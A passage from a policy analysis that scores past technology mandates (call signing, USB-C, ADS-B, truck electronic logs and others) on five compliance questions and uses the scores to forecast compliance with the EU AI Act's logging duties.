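The blocking rule would make each receiving company check incoming calls and refuse certain unsigned ones. Companies can't sensibly refuse all unsigned calls today, because in TransNexus' data that would cut off 45 percent of the calls their customers receive. The FCC's version avoids this by covering only calls that arrive over an IP connection from within the United States, where a legitimate call should almost always have a signature.

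The FCC also wants each company to investigate the companies that send it calls and to stop serving those that send illegal ones. It proposed a starting fine of $2,500 per call for failing to do so, and $1,000 per call for a wrong level or a missing signature. At $1,000 a call, Lingo's fine would have started at almost $4 million, about four times what it paid.

The weak point is the older circuits, because unsigned calls that arrive over them would escape the blocking rule. The FCC asked whether dishonest companies would respond by giving up IP connections entirely. The ban on using older circuits would be hard to enforce against a company that says it chose the cheapest route, since the FCC would have to prove intent.

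The duty to sign calls as they leave an older link would also make the statistics overstate how much the service had improved. Nearly all of the new signatures would be at level C, which doesn't confirm that the caller has the right to use the number. They would help investigators by showing where a call re-entered the IP network. But if the total share of signed calls rose to 90 percent while the share at level A or B stayed near 40, people answering the phone would have little more protection against false numbers.

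### Since the proposal

The government published the proposal in the *Federal Register*, its official journal, on 9 July 2026, which started the public comment period. The rules would take effect at least 12 months after the FCC adopts and publishes a final version.

The FCC wants the Governance Authority's board to refuse or withdraw tokens when a company seems unlikely to obey the rules. In August the board opposed much of the FCC's plan in STI-GA's *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026). The board's members come from phone companies, cable companies and Google, and they argued that they should not have to decide whether to shut out their own competitors. They also asked the FCC to see how its other anti-robocall rules work first.

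The board called the system a success that "is working as envisioned". It sees the purpose of signatures as helping investigators trace illegal calls, and by that measure a signature with the wrong level still works, because it names the company that signed. The FCC also wants the levels to be trustworthy enough for companies to use in blocking and labelling calls. The two bodies disagree partly about which result to measure.

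The FCC's robocall vote of 19 November 2026 dealt with access to phone numbers and left the signing proposal pending. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC barred several Chinese telecoms firms from obtaining US numbers directly. *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* (Telecompaper) reports that internet phone companies will also need new national security certifications to get numbers directly. These rules may keep some dishonest companies out, but they don't stop an older link in the chain from dropping a signature.

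### The small carriers' objections

Small carriers object mainly to the cost. NTCA (2026), the trade association for rural phone and broadband companies, told the FCC in June that its members have 30 employees on average and must recover the cost of regulation from a small number of customers. It said this in a related case about checking customers' identities, but the same reasoning applies to signing. If new equipment cost $300,000, for example, a company with 3,000 customers would pay $100 per customer, while one with a million would pay 30 cents.

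Resellers have a different complaint. WISPA, which represents wireless internet companies, said that abolishing the resellers' exemption would give them a duty they couldn't meet, because they have no equipment on which to install the signing software. The FCC accepted this argument and now proposes to keep the exemption and ask resellers only to choose the level.

The hardest dispute is over what to do with the older links. In 2025 the FCC proposed requiring companies that keep them to carry the signature another way. One method is to send it separately over the internet, so that the receiving company can match it to the incoming call. According to Mintz's July 2025 edition of the same update, NTCA supported the proposal, while USTelecom, whose members include some of the largest carriers, doubted that the necessary infrastructure existed. INCOMPAS, which represents competitors of the traditional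 phone companies, joined another trade group in asking for a firm deadline for everyone to move to IP. The two groups saw no reasonable technical or economic excuse for companies in the middle of a call's path to keep old equipment.

A deadline would put much of the cost on the carriers with the fewest customers to share it. A separate path for signatures would spare them that cost, but companies at both ends would have to build and run a second system for links that the FCC is trying to get rid of.

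## Combining the tests into a forecast

The tests for visibility, cost, checkpoints, chains and penalties often give conflicting results. A drone module is cheap, but nobody turns away a drone that lacks one. Apple loses by opening its phones to rival headsets, but it faces a very large fine if it refuses. The simplest way to combine the tests is to ask the same five questions of every mandate, score each answer 0, 1 or 2, and add the scores.

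| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see compliance? | Only the regulated party knows | Inspectors can tell, or outsiders see part of it | Anyone can check cheaply |
| Is the net cost small? | Heavy cost, or loss of a valued income or advantage | Noticeable cost | Little cost, or a gain |
| Is there a checkpoint? | Nobody refuses service | Someone warns, or sometimes refuses | Someone routinely refuses |
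| Does the signal survive without many parties' cooperation? | Several others must act | One or two others must act | The regulated party can do it alone |
| Can penalties reach those who must comply? | No effective penalty | Penalties are possible but weak or rare | A serious penalty is credible |

The visibility question should be whether outsiders can tell proper compliance from the cheapest version the wording allows, because companies tend to choose the cheapest version. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from banking. An international standard let large banks choose, within a set range, how big a buffer to hold against failure. Banks typically chose the most profitable end, although it was also the riskiest.

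### Scoring the past mandates

In the table below, a mandate counts as followed if at least about two thirds of the relevant items reached the level named in the last column. The scores are judgments, and another scorer could reasonably set many of them a point higher or lower.

| Mandate | Visible | Cost | Checkpoint | Chain | Penalty | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B on aircraft | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Followed: probably most planes that need it |
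| USB-C on phones | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Followed: nearly all new phones |
| HTTPS on federal websites | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Followed: about 70% of domains |
| V-chip | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Not followed: 15% of parents had used it |
| DMARC at "reject" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Followed: about 75% of domains |
| Apple's nine features | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Followed so far: deadlines met |
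| Remote ID on drones | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Not followed: about half of commercial drones |
| IPv6 on federal websites | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Not followed: about 20% |
| CableCARD | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Not followed: about 1% of cards in customers' own equipment |
| Call signing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Not followed: 55% of calls arrive signed |
| GOSIP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Not followed: agencies stayed with TCP/IP |

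Treating a total of 6 or more as a forecast that the mandate will be followed gives the right answer in nine of the eleven cases. Forecasting failure every time would have been right in six.

The score is wrong in two cases, the V-chip and Remote ID. The V-chip's penalties fell on television makers, but its result depended on parents, and it lost only one point for that on the chain question. The Remote ID score treats all drone owners as one group, whether or not their drones came with the function.

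Totals are also a poor guide to the size of a failure. Call signing and CableCARD both score 3, yet more than half of calls arrive signed.

### Whether five questions are better than one

There is some evidence for using equal weights, though they look crude. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, described an attempt to predict how professors would rate 111 psychology graduate students from their test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their colleges. An equally weighted sum of the three had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. The admissions committee's own judgments, which could be compared for only 23 of the students, had a correlation of 0.19. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to use but bad at combining it.

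Weights fitted to past data can do better only with enough data, which Dawes put at 15 to 20 observations for each predictor. Five questions would therefore need 75 to 100 mandates, but the table has eleven.

Three of the questions each sort the table as well alone as all five do together. A forecaster who looked only for a 2 on visibility, only for a 2 on the chain, or only for some kind of checkpoint would also have been right nine times out of eleven. With so few cases, the table can't show that five questions beat one. All five are still worth keeping because the single questions fail on different mandates, and relying on only one would leave a forecaster open to its particular errors.

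Cost does worst alone, with seven right at best. That fits the deterrence condition, where cost is only one of the terms.

Adding the scores also ignores how the answers interact. If a mandate scores 0 on both visibility and checkpoints, its forecast should be near the bottom of the range, whatever the penalty.

### Two rules for the same oil tankers

Two sets of rules on oil pollution from tankers, which are not in the table, offer a further test. Tankers used to rinse their tanks with sea water and dump the oily mixture overboard. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates the total at a million tons or more a year. One set of rules in MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, limited how much oil a captain could discharge. The other required equipment that kept oil and water apart or cleaned the tanks with crude oil.

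Oil and shipping companies generally supported the limits. Careful procedures could save about $17,000 a voyage by wasting less oil. The companies opposed the equipment rules because separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage. A forecast based on cost or industry support would have predicted better compliance with the limits than with the equipment rules.

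The opposite happened. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* found that compliance with the equipment rule was much higher, although the two rules covered the same countries over the same period. Inspectors could look for the equipment in any port, and the port state could detain a ship that lacked it. Catching an illegal discharge usually meant finding the ship at sea, and for some breaches only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute.

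The discharge limits score 5 (1, 1, 0, 2 and 1) and the equipment rule scores 7 (1, 0, 2, 2 and 2). The scores rank the two rules correctly, but the gap is small for such a large difference in behaviour. One reason is that the five questions leave out how often a party can break the rule. A shipowner decides about ballast tanks once, while a captain can discharge oil on every voyage.

### Other things the score leaves out

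Parker and Nielsen's *Compliance* sets out 14 questions, adapted from the "Table of Eleven" that Dick Ruimschotel developed with the Dutch Ministry of Justice to judge whether new laws could be enforced. The list covers several matters missing from the five questions, such as whether people know the rule, can afford to follow it, and accept its purpose. Parker and Nielsen use the list to guide inquiry and don't add up a total.

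Knowledge of the rules may affect compliance less than one would expect. *Explaining Regulatory Non-compliance*, by Elffers, van der Heijden and Hezemans, analysed a survey on two Dutch laws that used a technique to protect respondents who admitted breaking them. Social norms, deterrence and the gains from breaking the law explained what people reported, but knowledge of the rules did not. The Remote ID record, however, suggests that ignorance matters when a duty falls on hobbyists and farmers instead of companies with lawyers.

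### Choosing cases with the outcome known

All eleven mandates were famous or well documented before anyone scored them, and the scorer knew how each had turned out. This makes the score look better than it is. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases picked without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed every time.

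Random selection would not solve the problem with so few cases, because a very small random sample can easily be unrepresentative, as Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*. Scoring mandates before their results are in would work better. The table also leaves out mandates whose results nobody can count, such as the 2025 target for IPv6 inside federal networks, so it underrepresents duties that are hard to see.

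A second objection is that governments may mandate what is already happening. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, made this point about international treaties, which countries mostly obey with little enforcement. Their analogy is a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and concludes that cutting rehearsals did no harm, when the orchestras had switched to easier pieces. Countries likewise tend to sign treaties that require little beyond what they would do anyway.

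"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" proposes measuring a treaty's "depth", or how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done anyway. In the paper's model of a tariff agreement, the threat of two periods of retaliation can support a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent. Demanding rules thus need much stronger enforcement than easy ones.

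USB-C and HTTPS were spreading before governments required them. Without those two cases, the score is right in seven cases out of nine and always predicting failure would be right in six, so the remaining evidence for the method is one extra correct case. However, ADS-B, DMARC and Apple's nine features required larger changes, and all three score at least 6.

### Software that anyone can copy

A phone or an aircraft transmitter passes through a factory, an importer and usually a shop, where an authority can stop it. The software mandates in the table also applied to organisations with known addresses, such as federal agencies, phone companies and Apple. None of the eleven mandates depended on compliance from people who could copy a program and change it at home.

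Open-weight AI models, whose parameters anyone can download, are of that kind. Developers can build identifying patterns into these models, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, making the patterns resistant to later modification is an open problem. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, concludes that controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI that takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. It advises caution about copying the way governments treated encryption when AI is both dangerous and widely accessible.

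It is more practical to forecast each group separately. Suppose identifiable companies produce 70 percent of the relevant items and comply for 80 percent of them, while people running their own copies produce the rest and comply for 10 percent. Overall coverage is 59 percent (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1). A forecast based only on the companies would be 21 points too high.

### What other comparisons concluded for AI

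Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, compared four efforts: a European project on measuring nanomaterials, the EU's INSPIRE directive on sharing environmental map data, telecommunications since the 1860s, and the internet. They chose cases that differed in period, sector and outcome. They acknowledge that the cases lean towards Europe and North America, that the study simplifies long histories, and that other researchers might interpret them differently.

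They give more weight to the design of a standard than to the incentives of those who must use it. They found INSPIRE too rigid because its specifications, written in 2007 for fixed datasets, could not handle live sensor data. But the directive's record also looks like formal compliance. By 2023 users could access more than 95 percent of the datasets, but the quality was uneven, and Greece and Italy ran separate systems for domestic and EU use. A flexible standard might have reduced the cost of one shared system, but it would not have removed the two countries' worries about sovereignty.

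The two approaches differ most over government purchasing. Faveri and colleagues say that US government procurement helped the internet protocols defeat OSI. GOSIP, the same government's order to buy OSI, complicates that account. *Position* (2026), which calls for common technical protocols in AI governance, also expresses hope that purchasing rules will spread the standards it proposes. GOSIP's total of 1 suggests that such rules work only if someone refuses purchases that don't comply.

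Narayanan and colleagues report on workshops that two Washington think tanks held in 2022. The participants studied sectors with well-established standards (banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices), which made it easier to learn how working systems operate than why mandates fail.

The workshops emphasize help and publicity more than the five questions do. An intergovernmental body that fights money laundering publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and 72 of the 98 countries it had listed improved enough to come off the lists. So public shaming can work as a penalty when the breach is visible. Small American firms can get free advice on workplace safety from consultants who don't report violations to inspectors. But the same system has inspectors who usually arrive unannounced and can issue fines, so its record doesn't show that help alone would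 work.

Nobody has shown that any of these comparisons improves predictions about AI. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues recommend designing future workshops to measure whether adding history helps.

### From a score to a probability

The table gives a starting rate for each band of scores. All three mandates that scored 8 or more were followed, compared with two of the four that scored 5 to 7 and none of the four that scored 4 or less. With only 11 cases, forecasts of 100, 50 and 0 percent would be far too confident.

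A standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each band. The top band then has four successes in five cases, or 80 percent, the middle band stays at 50 percent, and the bottom band has one success in six, or 17 percent. This correction amounts to assuming that every success rate was equally likely before anyone saw the data. The same assumption also gives a range for each band that has a four in five chance of containing the true rate.

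| Total | Followed | Corrected rate | Four-in-five range | Range to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 3 of 3 | 80% | 56–97% | 50–90% |
| 5–7 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 25–75% | 25–75% |
| 0–4 | 0 of 4 | 17% | 2–37% | 5–40% |

The last column moves the outer ends of the ranges towards the middle to allow for hindsight. That adjustment is a judgment. The result is the probability that at least two thirds of the relevant items will reach the chosen level by a given date, not a forecast of the share itself.

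A forecaster then picks a figure inside the range using facts the questions don't cover. A rule that parties can break every day belongs near the lower end, and one that manufacturers satisfy once at the factory belongs near the upper end. If a rule already has several years of measurements, the trend is better evidence than the score.

### Recording the forecast

A forecast such as "companies will largely comply" can never be wrong, because nobody knows what would count as failure. A usable record contains:

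1. The exact claim, with the level, the denominator and the threshold.
2. The published figure that will settle it, and a substitute in case publication stops.
3. The date on which someone will check.
4. The probability and the five scores behind it.
5. The event that would change the forecast before then.

For example, a forecaster could predict that at least two thirds of calls in TransNexus' figures for December 2027 will arrive signed. If the company stops publishing, the forecaster uses its last figure from the second half of 2027, or cancels the forecast if there isn't one. Call signing's total of 3 gives a probability of 5 to 40 percent. But the signed share rose from 38 percent in September 2025 to almost 55 percent in August 2026, so a 55 percent probability of reaching two thirds is more reasonable. A change in the sample of calls would be a reason to revise that probability.

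The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 55 percent forecast scores about 0.20 if the event happens and 0.30 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

One result can't show whether a 55 percent forecast was sensible. Over a few dozen forecasts, the average Brier score can be compared with 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50 percent, and events given a 70 percent chance should happen about seven times in ten. When a forecast fails, the five recorded scores help show which answer was wrong. The original entry should stay unchanged, and any revision should be dated and added below it.

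## Forecasting compliance with AI logging rules

AI logs are records that a company keeps about itself, and an authority or a claimant may later use them against it. American truck drivers have kept records of this kind for decades. Because tired drivers cause crashes, US law limits them to 14 hours of work a day, of which they may spend at most 11 driving. They used to write their hours in paper logbooks, which people in the trade called "comic books". The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) explains that paper made violations easy to hide, and that drivers paid by the mile had a motive to hide them.

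### The American electronic logs

On 18 December 2017 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, began requiring nearly all trucks to carry an electronic logging device. The device connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. Penalties for drivers without one were light at first and rose on 1 April 2018. Trucks with engines from before 2000 are exempt.

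Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied what happened after the mandate. According to Walton College's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, they used four million roadside inspections and all crashes that firms had to report to the federal government between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these companies as a control group and compared changes there with changes at small firms over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all trucks alike, such as a busy year for freight.

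*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the three researchers' own article in MHL News, gives the share of inspections in which an independent driver with one truck had intentionally broken the hours rules, for example by driving too long or falsifying the log.

| Period | Inspections with an intentional violation |
|---|---|
| Before the mandate | 10.6% |
| Light enforcement, December 2017 to March 2018 | 8.0% |
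| Strict enforcement, April to September 2018 | 6.0% |

The rate fell by 43 percent overall, then levelled off at 5 to 6 percent. The researchers attributed the levelling off to inspections being rare. A driver who doesn't expect to meet an inspector can still earn more by driving longer.

Crashes did not fall after the mandate, although the Department of Transportation had estimated in 2015 that it would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. One-truck firms averaged 11.6 percent more crashes a week in 2018 than in the same months of 2017, while the large companies had a slight drop that could easily have been chance. Inspectors also recorded more unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. The weekly count rose from 248 to 356, or 43 percent, for one-truck firms and by 6.5 percent for the large companies. Walton College's summary gives a smaller increase of 26 percent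 for one-truck firms.

The researchers suspect that drivers drove faster to make up for the hours they had lost. Criminologists call this offence displacement, where people monitored more closely for one kind of violation commit more of another. The evidence that crashes stayed level relative to the large companies is stronger than the evidence that they rose, and the data end nine months after the mandate began. FreightWaves' *DOT* describes a later Department of Transportation report to Congress, which found that the devices had reduced hours violations but that recent events made the effect on safety hard to assess.

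The mandate partly succeeded at the "working" level but has no proven result at the "effective" level. Small firms accounted for nearly all of the change because large ones were already keeping electronic logs for their own reasons. The pattern will probably be similar with AI, since large providers already log heavily to find faults and bill customers.

### Devices certified by their makers

The 2018 figures also predate most of the trouble with the devices themselves. Makers certify their own products as meeting the federal specification, and the FMCSA then lists them publicly. The agency told Land Line (*Can FMCSA actually fix the ELD system?*, 2026) that self-certification had made it easy to register noncompliant devices or re-register revoked ones. In July 2026 the list contained 955 devices, and the agency had revoked 82 since the start of 2025.

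On 12 November 2026 another 133 electronic logging devices (ELDs) came off the FMCSA's certified list, the most removed at one time (Lockridge, 2026, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*). The agency revoked 121 of them and the makers withdrew 12. The 133 equal about one in seven of the devices listed in July. The FMCSA accused some makers of helping trucking companies falsify their logs. A few of the false records showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour.

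Canada requires an independent body to certify each device first. Transport Canada's *List of electronic logging devices* has 106 entries, about a ninth of the American total in July. The American market is much larger, so the ratio doesn't measure fraud. But an American inspector may encounter any of several hundred devices that nobody outside the maker has tested.

Nobody knows how common tampering is, because the counts include only what inspectors recognise.

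- Inspectors recorded 58,382 falsified driver records in 2025, which made this the second most cited driver violation, according to FreightWaves' *The 2026 CVSA Roadcheck Opened Yesterday* (2026).
- In a three-day inspection campaign in May 2026, they ordered 146 drivers off the road for tampering with a device and 266 for false records (Truckers News' *Roadcheck results*).
- The campaign covered 54,575 inspections, as FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) reports, so inspectors found tampering in about 0.3 percent and false records in about 0.5 percent.

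The campaign figures probably understate how common tampering is. In February, the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, the inspectors' organisation, had announced the campaign's dates and its focus on tampering, so drivers who had tampered could stay at home for those three days.

Since 1 April 2026, inspectors have been able to take a driver off the road for a log falsified by tampering, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering in crosshairs for CVSA's annual Roadcheck blitz* (2026). When the FMCSA revokes a device, its users have about two months to replace it. After that, inspectors treat anyone still using it as having no log and order them off the road. The consequences of a maker's false certificate therefore fall mostly on its customers, including any who bought the device in good faith.

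The Alliance found that companies cited for tampering had a crash rate nearly 56 percent higher than others (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate*). Tampering may not be the cause, because a company that falsifies its logs may also neglect its brakes. The figure still suggests that an authority could use signs of tampering to decide which companies to inspect.

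The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade group, now wants independent certification, as in Canada. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that three of the group's six recommendations would need no new regulation. The FMCSA had tightened its vetting about a year earlier but had not required independent certification. Honest trucking companies have a commercial reason to support the change, since they lose business to rivals whose drivers work illegal hours.

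### European tachographs

European lorries carry a tachograph, a sealed recorder that does the same job. An independent laboratory tests the security of each model, and a national authority must then approve the model before anyone can sell it. Approved workshops install the tachographs and check them every two years.

Tachographs fitted to new lorries since June 2019 contain a short-range radio. Police at the roadside can query a passing lorry and receive a short list of warning signs, such as an attempted security breach or a missing driver card. They use this data to decide which lorries to stop, but EU law doesn't let them issue a fine based on it alone. They must delete the data within three hours unless it points to a possible violation.

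Suppose that 1,000 lorries pass, 20 of them with a falsified record, and that officers have time to stop 20. If they choose at random, they will find 0.4 offenders on average. Suppose the radio then flags 50 of the 1,000 lorries, including 14 of the 20 offenders. Officers who stop 20 of the flagged lorries at random will find 5.6 offenders on average, or 14 times as many.

This also means European and American tampering rates aren't comparable, since officers who stop mainly suspicious lorries will find a higher rate of tampering than exists on the road.

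### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act resembles the American arrangement more than the European one. For most uses it lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies. Independent bodies check some biometric systems and many AI systems inside regulated products.

The duty to record events is in Article 12. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

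- spotting situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The rules specify minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

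The law gives no such list for recruitment software. The provider has to decide which events are "relevant", and could record only start times, software versions and error messages. An authority could reasonably object that nobody can monitor a ranking tool without seeing its rankings, but it would have to inspect the log and win that argument, possibly in court. Until an authority or a standard clarifies the law, its vagueness favors the providers who log the least.

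Providers and deployers must both keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the text for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the matching rule for deployers. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

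The phrase "under its control" divides log-keeping sensibly when the provider or the deployer runs the system on its own servers. It is less clear when the deployer uses the system through a cloud service that neither of them owns, and each may assume that the other has the logs.

Six months is also short for the people the logs are meant to help. A rejected applicant who learns eight months later of a pattern of unfair rejections may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the evidence. An authority could argue that the purpose of recruitment software calls for a longer period, but six months is the only figure the law specifies.

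Small deployers may struggle to prove that they kept their logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists proof of log retention among the likely gaps at smaller companies.

Even apart from the later dates and the exemption for older systems, the duty now covers fewer systems than under the original Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether AI inside a regulated product can count as high-risk. Its recitals exclude AI that only assists users, optimises performance or automates work for convenience. They also leave it to the provider to decide whether the system is intended to prevent risks to health or safety. Under GOSIP, too, the party with the duty decided whether it applied. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit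 the Act's requirements where other product law already gives equal protection.

### The logging standard

A detailed standard could specify which events a log must contain, and two are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model (a shared structure for the entries) for AI logs. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are adopting it and writing a second standard, prEN 18229-1, with the AI Act in mind.

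In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that the European standard, *prEN 18229-1*, had gone out for public comment. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish *prEN 18229-1* on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 (*prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, 2025) on 14 June 2027.

That leaves about six months before the logging duty begins in December 2027. The entry for prEN 18229-1 lists the comment stage as due on 12 February 2025, but it began on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. If the remaining steps slip by half as much, the standard will not be ready when the duty begins.

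A published standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and the Commission can refuse if the text doesn't cover the legal requirement. A company that builds its logs in early 2027 will therefore probably work from drafts.

### Logging duties elsewhere

Other jurisdictions have narrower duties. California's civil rights rules on automated hiring tools took effect in October 2025 and require employers to keep the data from such tools for four years, eight times the EU minimum. The rules cover the data an employer has but don't require a logging function. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, let a service give a user AI-generated content without a visible label if the user asks, but the service must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

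A multinational provider may find it cheapest to build one log that meets the strictest rule it faces. If so, California's retention period could affect practice in Europe more than the AI Act's does, at least for recruitment tools.

### What a log costs

Storing logs costs almost nothing. An AI agent that completed a million runs a day and logged 50 kilobytes per run, enough for roughly 8,000 words of plain text, would produce 50 gigabytes of logs a day.

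1. A million entries of 50 kilobytes make 50 gigabytes a day.
2. Six months is about 183 days, so the archive grows to about 9,150 gigabytes, or 9 terabytes.
3. At $0.023 per gigabyte per month, a common price for standard cloud storage, the full archive costs about $210 a month.

The company pays about $0.000007 per run. The bill stays small under much heavier assumptions.

| Change to the example | Size of the archive | Cost per month |
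|---|---|---|
| None | 9 TB | $210 |
| Keep logs for four years | 73 TB | $1,700 |
| 5 megabytes per run, for example with images | 915 TB | $21,000 |

Making the logs searchable costs more than storing them. If a log service charges $0.50 for each gigabyte it takes in, that fee adds $750 a month in the original example. Engineers also have to write the logging code and maintain it as the product changes. For a provider with one small product, this work could easily cost a hundred times as much as the storage.

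Legal exposure may cost even more. Suppose a provider faces 20 claims a year worth €50,000 each. Without logs, claimants can prove little and win a fifth of the cases, which costs the provider €200,000. With logs, they win two fifths, which costs it €400,000. Keeping logs therefore costs the provider an extra €200,000 a year, even though it can use some of them to prove it was not at fault.

The result reverses if courts hold the absence of logs against the provider. If claimants won four fifths of the cases when the provider had no logs, it would lose €800,000 a year, and keeping logs would save it €400,000. EU law is moving this way for some harms. Under a new product liability directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce. The directive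 covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not an unfair rejection for a job, so its effect on logging should be strongest for AI in machines and medical products.

Privacy and security also cost money. A useful recruitment log has to contain, or point to, the applicant's CV and the score it received. Six months of such entries is a large store of personal data that would attract thieves. If the annual chance of a $5 million breach is 1 percent, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, about 20 times the storage bill in the first example. A company can reduce the risk by storing names separately from the rest of the log and giving few people access to both.

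Data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it, which is in tension with keeping logs. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, treats the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules. A company that wants to keep logs for longer has to justify it. Some will delete everything as soon as the law allows, both for privacy and because they think old logs can only help claimants.

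### Scoring the duty

The table scores both duties at the "working" level. The scores for truck logs have the benefit of hindsight.

| Question | Truck logs | AI logs | Reason for the AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see compliance? | 1 | 1 | Inspectors can judge a log if they ask for it |
| Is the net cost small? | 0 | 1 | Storage is cheap, but legal exposure is not |
| Is there a checkpoint? | 1 | 0 | Few customers refuse a system with poor logs |
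| Does the signal survive without many parties? | 1 | 1 | Provider and deployer both have to act |
| Can penalties reach those who must comply? | 2 | 1 | Large fines are possible, but no authority has yet imposed one for logs |
| Total | 5 | 4 | |

A total score of 4 gives a 5 to 40 percent probability that at least two thirds of systems will have working logs. Truck logs score only one point higher, but inspection differs greatly in practice. Inspectors carry out millions of truck checks a year and may ask a driver for the log at any weigh station, whereas the provider of a recruitment tool may never meet an inspector.

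The AI logging duty should be easier in one respect. A driver near the legal limit on hours has a reason to falsify the log, and may have one again the next day. An AI company usually has no reason to alter an entry until something goes wrong, and by then it may have millions of entries, so routine falsification is unlikely. The greater danger is that companies will record too little, because they can design a sparse log once and then save money and reduce their legal risk every day afterwards.

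If only the high-risk system has to keep logs, an employer could also move the sensitive part of a decision to a recruiter's private notes or a general chatbot. The official system's log would then be complete but of little use to an investigator. Nobody has studied whether this displacement happens.

### A forecast for each level

The forecasts below are inferences from the truck record, the score and the state of the standards. They cover all AI systems in use in the EU on 2 December 2029 for the high-risk purposes in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, including systems exempt because of their age. For each level from "installed" to "working", the forecast is whether at least two thirds of these systems will reach it. That threshold makes little sense for "used" and "effective", so the table names an event for those levels instead.

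| Level | What would have to be true | Probability | Observation that would overturn the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | The system can record events automatically | 90% | Early inspections find many systems with no logging function |
| Switched on | The responsible company has kept the logs for six months | 50% | Early inspections find logs at nearly every deployer, or at fewer than half |
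| Working | An outsider can reconstruct a past decision from the log | 15% | A listed standard requires inputs and outputs for each decision, and authorities begin testing for them |
| Used | An authority has published a penalty that rests at least partly on missing or inadequate logs | 40% | Several national authorities announce logging inspections in 2028, or most still lack staff then |
| Effective | A study with a comparison group finds that the duty reduced harmful decisions or accidents | 5% | Researchers gain access to decisions from before and after the duty began |

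The 15 percent forecast is in the lower half of the range because some systems are exempt. Suppose a quarter of the systems in use in late 2029 are exempt and 15 percent of those have working logs anyway. For two thirds of all systems to have working logs, about 84 percent of the non-exempt systems would need them. A more likely figure is 43 percent, if 95 percent have a logging function, companies keep the logs for 75 percent of those, and an outsider can follow 60 percent of the logs they keep. The overall share would then be about 36 percent.

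Large providers are likely to do better than this average. Their customers include banks and hospitals that answer to their own regulators, so some will ask for usable logs before buying.

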